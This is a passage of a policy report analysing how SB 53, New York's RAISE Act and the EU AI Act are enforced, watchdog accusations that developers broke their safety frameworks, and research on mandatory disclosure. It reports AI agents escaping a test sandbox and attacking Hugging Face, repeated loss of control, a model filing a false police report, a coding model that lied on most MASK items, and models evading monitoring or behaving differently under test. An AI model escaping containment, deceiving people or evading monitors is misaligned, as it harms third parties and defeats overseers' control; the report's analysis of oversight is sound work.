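SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation, even if they can't show that it was dangerous. Failing to follow a framework is now a violation, so a safety tester who reports a skipped evaluation is protected even if the model turns out to be harmless. The tester can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a state hotline, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate.

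Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who makes a report and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. Directors would find it difficult to claim later that they had not known about a breach.

If the company fired the tester two months after the report, she would first have to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. A court could order temporary relief while the case continued, and the order would stay in force during an appeal.

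SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who trains models and notices a skipped test may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. Outside contractors, who do some of the testing, may have neither protection.

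The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law. New York's Attorney General might also learn of a breach from incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, because the office that receives them must consider passing them on. A summary might show, for instance, that a company had not run an assessment it had promised in its framework.

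Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must report to the legislature each year on the employee reports the office has reviewed. The information will be anonymized and aggregated, but it should give a first indication of whether employees are using the law.

### Enforcement in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials a comparable power.

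The maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion based on 2024 revenue, or 10,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

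Article 101 allows a fine if a company intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models;
- ignores a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate;
- disobeys an order to take corrective measures.

Breaking a framework is not on this list. If a signatory of the Code skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the AI Office would have to show that the company had also broken the Act, most likely Article 55. The skipped test would be good evidence, but the company could argue that it had complied with the Act in another way. California's Attorney General would need to prove only that the company had broken its promise.

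Signing the Code affects the size of a fine as well as the focus of an investigation. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount, so a signatory that had kept most of them might pay less. The Act does not specify whether breaking a commitment could increase the fine.

If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk in a particular way during talks about possible measures, the Commission can also adopt a decision that makes the offer binding. The resulting obligation is the closest European equivalent to the American duty to comply with a framework, although it covers only commitments that the Commission chooses to accept.

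The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

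### What the AI Office has done so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. Mills dates the requests to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them.

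OpenAI and Anthropic also received questions about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring because it considered the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

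Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Commission could open its first formal cases in December, though the decision may slip into January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had not yet fined any developer under these rules.

The cases may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and a company could argue that a model in an internal test was not on any market. If the model shared a training run with one already on sale, the Commission could respond by citing its guidelines on internal models.

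In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups ask the Office to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. This criticism is fair, since the Office can fine a company for a misleading answer only if it can discover that the answer was misleading.

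### Could federal law displace the state duties?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called pre-emption. A state cannot exempt itself from this rule, so it applies to the RAISE Act even though the Act, unlike SB 53, has no clause giving way to federal law.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 does not pre-empt SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. The commission would need authority from Congress to adopt such a standard, and states would probably argue that it has none. No court appears to have ruled that federal law pre-empts either act. xAI does not argue pre-emption in its lawsuit over California's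 training-data law.

Congress could settle the question by passing a law, and members proposed several in 2026:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June | Pre-empt state AI laws for three years |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
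| Schatz–Warner bill, September | Create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with daily penalties |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also override state laws, but in exchange it would let the federal government block unsafe models, which goes well beyond California's power to fine their developers. If the final law did not also require companies to publish their frameworks, though, the public could lose access to documents it can read now.

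How much of the state laws survived would depend on the federal law's wording. For example, Congress could override only the rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk and leave the whistleblower protections in place.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and the White House was moving away from regulation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding on another round of AI bills. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's duties begin.

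## What have the first accusations of non-compliance shown?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework, in February and September 2026. OpenAI denies both accusations, and California's Attorney General does not appear to have acted publicly on either. The state sued OpenAI in November over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, but it seems to be relying mainly on laws older than SB 53.

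### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI released this one without them. The safeguards are supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

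The framework in question was the Preparedness Framework, which was probably OpenAI's statutory framework at the time, because the company did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until May. OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework was only a voluntary policy, which SB 53 did not oblige it to follow. But unless it could point to another document, it would then be admitting that it had published no statutory framework for almost five months, which is a separate breach. In the replies Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the framework required, not whether it was binding.

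OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown this kind of autonomy.

The two readings give different results only for a model that has high cyber risk but lacks long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode rejected OpenAI's reading, writing that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

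A court would first have to decide how to interpret a company's own safety policy. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But a framework is not a contract, and OpenAI could reply that a company should not be penalized for breaking an unclear promise. The Attorney General's best answer would be that SB 53 exists to inform the public, so a court should read a promise as an ordinary reader would.

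The court might also ask whether OpenAI's clarification changed its framework. If the original text required the safeguards for every model rated High, a new condition would be a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish an amended framework. An explanation in a safety report is not an amended framework. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets still listed the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

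Even if the court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would need to decide whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither side's evidence settles the point, since a model that can finish a long coding task alone may still be unable to run a cyberattack for a week. The result could therefore depend on whether the state must prove that the model had long-range autonomy or OpenAI must prove that it did not.

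The safety report could also have misled someone who read only its introduction. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote there that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI could reasonably claim the good-faith defence, because it disclosed the possible shortfall in the same document.

The Midas Project would find it much harder to make this accusation under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which does not tie particular safeguards to its tiers. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in June instead of February, the Midas Project could still have accused it of breaking its voluntary policy, but would have struggled to show that it had broken the law.

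### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's second accusation on 14 September. The accusation concerns three releases: GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI failed to publish the risk tiers in its framework for any of them and, in particular, published no assessment of loss of control.

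This time the Frontier Governance Framework was clearly the binding document, but it is less clear what OpenAI promised in it. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four risk categories, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is a weaker commitment. It has also not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one.

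Two of OpenAI's other statements are firmer and omit the words "where appropriate". OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk, and that it uses the cyber tiers to make decisions. It also says that it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it does not expressly say that those details will include the tier.

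In the system cards, OpenAI instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework. It gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

That reply does not fully answer the accusation, because a statutory framework is itself binding and does not merely explain another policy. OpenAI's better argument is that the two sets of ratings overlap. The company's third cyber tier, for new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, resembles the "Critical" rating, which Forlini says means a model can autonomously execute advanced cyberattacks. A reader could reasonably infer that GPT-6 Astra belonged in the third tier.

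OpenAI does not seem to have changed its approach since the accusation. The headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, follow the Preparedness Framework's categories. The ratings in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also come from that framework, although the headline uses the word "tier".

| Category in the statutory framework | Tiers that OpenAI has defined | Closest rating for GPT-6.2 Astra |
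|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | High, for biological and chemical risks only |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No corresponding category |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | High for AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |

The overlap is good for cyberattacks and fairly good for biological and chemical weapons. It is poor for loss of control, because a self-improvement rating measures how well a model can help build better AI. A model that is bad at AI research could still be good at evading the people who monitor it.

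### Did OpenAI fail to assess the models, or only to publish the tiers?

Readers of a system card can see that a tier is missing, but they cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned one, because it may have recorded tiers in an internal document or in its Model Reports to the AI Office.

Suppose the Attorney General obtained an internal memo, written before the release of GPT-6 Astra, that put the model in tier 3 for cyber offence and tier 2 for loss of control. OpenAI would have done the assessment, so the dispute would be about publication. A court would have to decide whether a company that promises "details" of an assessment can leave out the conclusion. SB 53 would help the state, because it requires a large developer's transparency report to include a summary of the results, and a tier looks like a result. OpenAI would answer that it published its Preparedness ratings, which are also results.

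If no such memo existed, the accusation would be more serious, because OpenAI would have accepted the risks of three models without the review of tiers that its framework describes. It could still cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable", but it would need to explain why tiers were impractical for three releases in a row, just after writing them. This would be especially hard to explain for cyber offence, where OpenAI calls its tiers "measurable thresholds" that it uses for decisions.

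The missing assessment of loss of control shows why the distinction matters. OpenAI did not ignore the risk, and it published a lot of relevant evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on deception, on models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on outside evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. About 12 pages concern a model's ability to evade monitoring, one of the abilities that define OpenAI's second tier for loss of control. But readers have to work out for themselves which tier the evidence supports, and OpenAI remains free to say later that it supported a different one.

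OpenAI could fix the publication problem with a few sentences in each system card. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argues more broadly that companies have little excuse for breaking the law's rules, because they write those rules themselves and can change them. OpenAI could have deleted the tiers, or replaced them with its Preparedness ratings, before it released GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 would only have required it to publish the change and the reason for it.

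The second accusation, made in September, is stronger than the first mainly because a missing tier is easy to check. The Midas Project could compare a list of tiers with a system card, whereas in February it had to argue about the meaning of a condition and about an ability that nobody could measure reliably.

### What California's lawsuit alleges

When Fortune asked about the February accusation, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. In September it opened a formal investigation into a different incident, in which AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and was also monitoring the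 AI industry's compliance with California law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which lets a court stop conduct that interferes with rights the public shares. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight. He calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal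 policies".

That last allegation closely resembles a breach of a framework, but the state does not seem to be relying mainly on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the two older laws, and its opening paragraphs, which set out the main allegations, do not mention SB 53. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the amount in the Unfair Competition Law, rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still support the case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices and so lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

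Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. He wants any profits from the alleged violations and court orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The older laws have smaller penalties, though these can add up if a court counts many violations. One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe $1 million.

SB 53 is also poorly suited to the Hugging Face attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet the law's threshold for reporting incidents. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Newsom for choosing a narrower law over Wiener's original bill. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,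 but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the others either.

The duty to follow a framework is separate from the duty to report incidents, so the state could still have accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework was already in force in July. OpenAI writes in the security chapter that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with restricted outgoing connections "by default", and that its environments are "continuously monitored". The complaint alleges that the testing environment was flawed and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

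The promise to monitor looks like the stronger basis for an SB 53 claim, since a company that monitored its agents continuously should have noticed hundreds of them attacking another company. OpenAI could reply that it had monitors and they failed, which would not break a promise to have them. It could add that this chapter of its framework mainly concerns the theft of model weights, and that the framework covers internal models only in some cases. A promise to investigate every unexpected outgoing connection within an hour would have been much easier to enforce.

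OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The similar incidents at other laboratories would not be much of a defence if OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

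The state disputes how far OpenAI cooperated. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If true, this is a bad sign for SB 53's redaction rules, because a company that resisted could also keep its unredacted framework from the Attorney General for months.

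Advocacy groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Public Citizen and two other groups are also plaintiffs. The plaintiffs cite incidents at more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which may be hard for advocacy groups to show. If the suit succeeded, other groups might try to use the same law to enforce SB 53 indirectly.

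### Accusations against Google, Anthropic and xAI

The Midas Project has also criticised other developers, though not always for breaking a promise. Gallagher, who writes for the group, describes a dispute with Google over an update to Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini models reason for longer. The update, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

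Google's framework, which is probably also the one it uses to comply with the law, commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

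The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it, and the longer reasoning may explain some of the higher score. If Google did run the further evaluations, it kept its promise to evaluate. The remaining issue would be whether it published on time, because a transparency report on a new model is due by the day of its release. On Gallagher's account, Google would have been seven days late. A court would need to know which model Deep Think used, and Google could settle that with its internal records.

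Gallagher argues that Anthropic's statutory framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, promises too little. She says that it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Her criticism applies to SB 53 as much as to Anthropic, since the law allows such a framework.

The clearest accusation concerns xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI answered that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when it can act on a computer than when it only answers questions.

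This happened four months before SB 53 took effect, so xAI could not have broken the Act. If a statutory framework had contained the same limit, the Attorney General would have had an unusually simple case, because the score was well above the limit and a court would only have had to decide whether the limit covered coding models. xAI kept the limit in its first statutory framework but has since dropped it from the risk chapters.

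## What does research on mandatory disclosure in other industries show?

Mandatory disclosure laws have sometimes changed how companies behave, mostly where the disclosed information is a standard figure that people use to make decisions. They have had less effect where companies describe their own practices in their own words, as AI developers do in safety frameworks. Even for the best-known success, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, the evidence is weaker than admirers long believed.

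### Two theories of disclosure

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. They still thought disclosure could work if people saw and understood the information and chose differently because of it, and if companies then noticed and responded. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) calls this sequence an "action cycle".

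For example, a buyer who compares cars' star ratings for rollover risk may pick the more stable of two cars. If enough buyers do this, the maker of the other car has a reason to redesign it. The ratings won't lead to a redesign if buyers ignore them, or if the manufacturer blames its lost sales on the price.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reviewed studies of loan terms, medical consent forms and consumer contracts. They concluded that mandatory disclosure regularly fails because too many unlikely things must go right. Lawmakers must ask for the right facts, companies must present them honestly, and people, most of whom do not want to study the facts, must read them, understand them and make better choices as a result.

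*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of his co-authored book of the same name, uses mortgages to show why better design doesn't fix mandatory disclosure. An American agency tested new loan forms and produced one that people understood well in its experiments. But that form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing a real mortgage. Each new disclosure takes some attention away from all the others, and no single agency can reduce the total number.

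Critics of the book mostly accept its evidence about consumers but not its general conclusion. *TMI?*, a review by Bubb, argues that the book makes a sound case against disclosures meant to help people decide carefully, but that other disclosures aim simply to push behaviour in one direction. Bubb would test each policy separately instead of presuming that disclosure fails. Disclosure can also have effects that don't depend on ordinary consumers reading it. A reply in The Regulatory Review points out that a reporting duty can make a company examine itself, and that published accounts help investors and governments take fraudulent companies to court.

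Radin (2014), in *Less Than I Wanted To Know*, asks what would happen to consumers without disclosure mandates, since companies also write confusing fine print when no law requires them to. AI developers likewise wrote vague frameworks when these were voluntary, so repealing SB 53 would not produce clearer ones.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main argument does not apply very well to frameworks. It concerns standard information that a law requires one party to give another who faces a choice, such as a borrower or a patient. OpenAI does not give customers its framework before they use ChatGPT, and a framework can be useful even if only fifty specialists read it.

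Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can drive out better regulation, because lawmakers can enact it easily and few people oppose it. New York fits this pattern because it replaced a ban on unreasonably risky deployment with duties to publish and report. California is a less clear case, since the governor had vetoed the stricter bill before anyone proposed a publication duty in its place.

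### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post the grade from their latest health inspection in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results at the door. The rule took effect in January 1998, although some cities within the county adopted it later.

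In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used every inspection result in the county from 1996 to 1998, along with tax records of each restaurant's quarterly revenue. They found that the hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B, or about $20,000 a year for a restaurant taking $400,000.

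These results match the action cycle closely, but inspectors may instead have become more generous once a low grade could ruin a business. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food, and estimated that the cards had reduced these admissions by 20%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the finding on illness in 61% of the debates it identified. Fung, Graham and Weil had relied on the Los Angeles evidence when they made restaurant grades their model of good disclosure.

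Ho and colleagues came to re-examine the finding while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Their calculations showed that hospital admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20% change would be hard to detect. They therefore looked at Los Angeles again using data from 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study of hospital admissions had used only 1995 to 1999.

The longer record showed that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling. The original study had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including northern areas that the outbreak had affected less, so the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades.

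Between the periods before and after January 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17% in Los Angeles, but they also fell by about 17% in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy. Comparing the two therefore shows no effect from the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the neighbouring counties as if they had introduced grades, they found nearly the same apparent benefit there. They also showed that the original statistical model wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles.

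Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, for instance if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, and the outbreak explains the same pattern without them.

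Ho's team did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners responded to the grades. It is less clear that kitchens became safer, because the hospital figures were the main evidence that inspectors had not simply become more lenient. In its account of restaurant grading, the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, acknowledges grade inflation in San Diego and some evidence of growing leniency.

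A later experiment suggests that where people see a score also matters. San Francisco worked with the review site Yelp to show official hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one.

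### Toxic chemicals and mine safety

The US Toxics Release Inventory began in 1988, after an explosion at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains that Congress required factories to publish their toxic emissions every year, hoping that public pressure would make them pollute less. Reported releases then fell, and some chemical companies cut their emissions before the press or the public had reacted.

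It is uncertain how much of the decline the inventory caused. At oil refineries, much of the decline seems to have been a side effect of conventional rules limiting other pollutants. Over the inventory's first 26 years, releases fell far more in high-income areas than elsewhere, which suggests that publication helps most where neighbours have the money and influence to use it.

Measuring releases by weight also caused a problem. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp's *Information Disclosure Policy* found that when state governments published the raw data for local plants, the total weight of chemicals released fell, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. A plant could look much cleaner by cutting 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent, even if it released 50 more pounds of something very poisonous.

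Companies can also shift activity they would have to report to exempt sites. American power plants must report their greenhouse gas emissions if they emit more than 25,000 tons. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes a study of companies that owned plants above and below that threshold. Carbon dioxide emission rates fell at the plants that had to report, but rose by 25% to 60% at the same companies' plants below the threshold.

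A study of mines offers cleaner evidence that publication can improve safety. A law passed after the 2008 financial crisis required SEC-registered mine owners to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the law changed only where people could find them. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports.

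Safety citations and injuries fell at the mines whose owners had to include the records. Labour productivity fell too, as one would expect if the owners were spending more time on safety. Christensen and colleagues infer from share prices and investment funds' holdings that investors had become more aware of safety problems. The result is encouraging because the disclosure only had to bring existing facts to readers with influence over the company.

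### Documents that companies write in their own words

Statements on modern slavery are a much closer model for safety frameworks than restaurant grades, emissions or mine-safety records because, like frameworks, they are mostly prose about a company's own procedures. Since 2012, large retailers and manufacturers doing business in California have had to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. They must disclose "to what extent, if any", they audit suppliers or train staff, so a company can comply by saying that it does nothing.

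The UK's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken against slavery, or to state that they have taken none. The Act suggests topics for the statement but does not require them. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish, but the Act provides no fine. In 2019, an independent review commissioned by the government estimated that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all.

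SB 53 is stronger than either law, since developers must cover required topics and keep the promises they publish. It shares an important weakness with them, though, because a developer can comply by accurately describing a modest practice.

Listed American companies must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. Between 1996 and 2013, these reports grew longer, more repetitive and less specific, even though rich and attentive people read them. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, a 2017 paper by Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence, also found more boilerplate, meaning stock phrases that could appear in almost any company's report. Risk was one of the three topics that accounted for nearly all of the extra length.

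Specific risk disclosures seem to be more useful to readers than vague ones. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' risk sections mentioned particular people, places, organisations, dates and sums of money. Investors reacted more strongly to the more specific reports, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

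A researcher could apply the same method to frameworks. "We use appropriate safeguards" would score zero, while "The chief risk officer must approve any release after two outside laboratories have tested the model for 30 days" would score much higher. The measure would be crude, since a company could inflate its score with irrelevant names and dates, but researchers could use it to compare different companies' frameworks and different versions of the same framework.

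Another problem with reports on companies' social and environmental conduct is that companies can choose between many competing sets of recommendations. The Economics Observatory notes that critics call these an "alphabet soup", and that controversial industries such as tobacco and alcohol report more than others, partly to shape their reputations. The amount a company reports is therefore a poor guide to its conduct.

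### Why some disclosures work better than others

Standard numbers are not enough to make a disclosure work, as American nutrition labels show. AI researchers often hold these labels up as a model for their own field. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the labels have worked in practice. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. The agency later gave up random testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels.

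| Policy | What companies publish | Who can act on it | Who checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | A grade from an official inspection | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores, and more revenue for an A; effect on illness doubtful |
| Toxics Release Inventory | The weight of each chemical released | Neighbours, investors, state agencies | Nobody systematically, as of 2007 | Lower reported releases; cause and health benefit uncertain |
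| Mine-safety records | Official safety records | Investors | Federal mine inspectors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Nutrition labels | Standard figures | Shoppers | Agencies with little capacity | Many errors when officials checked |
| Risk sections of annual reports | The company's own account | Investors | SEC staff and courts | More length and more boilerplate |
| Modern slavery statements | The company's own account | Customers and campaigners | Nobody routinely | Many companies ignored the duty |

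Outside checking seems especially important. Officials inspect restaurants and mines and record the grades or citations, and the law only makes the companies show those records to more people. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and reports on whether it did so.

Risk sections became more general even though investors can act on them and both the SEC and the courts may examine them. This is probably because of how companies use them in lawsuits. A company whose share price collapses is safer if it has already warned of every imaginable problem, so its lawyers add warnings and rarely remove any. Similarly, after food companies had to label sesame, more products listed it, because nobody is likely to punish a company for listing an allergen unnecessarily.

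Companies have the opposite incentive when they write a framework. Its promises are binding, so their lawyers have reason to soften them. The result may still closely resemble a risk section, with long descriptions of danger and few definite commitments.

### Would the theorists expect frameworks to work?

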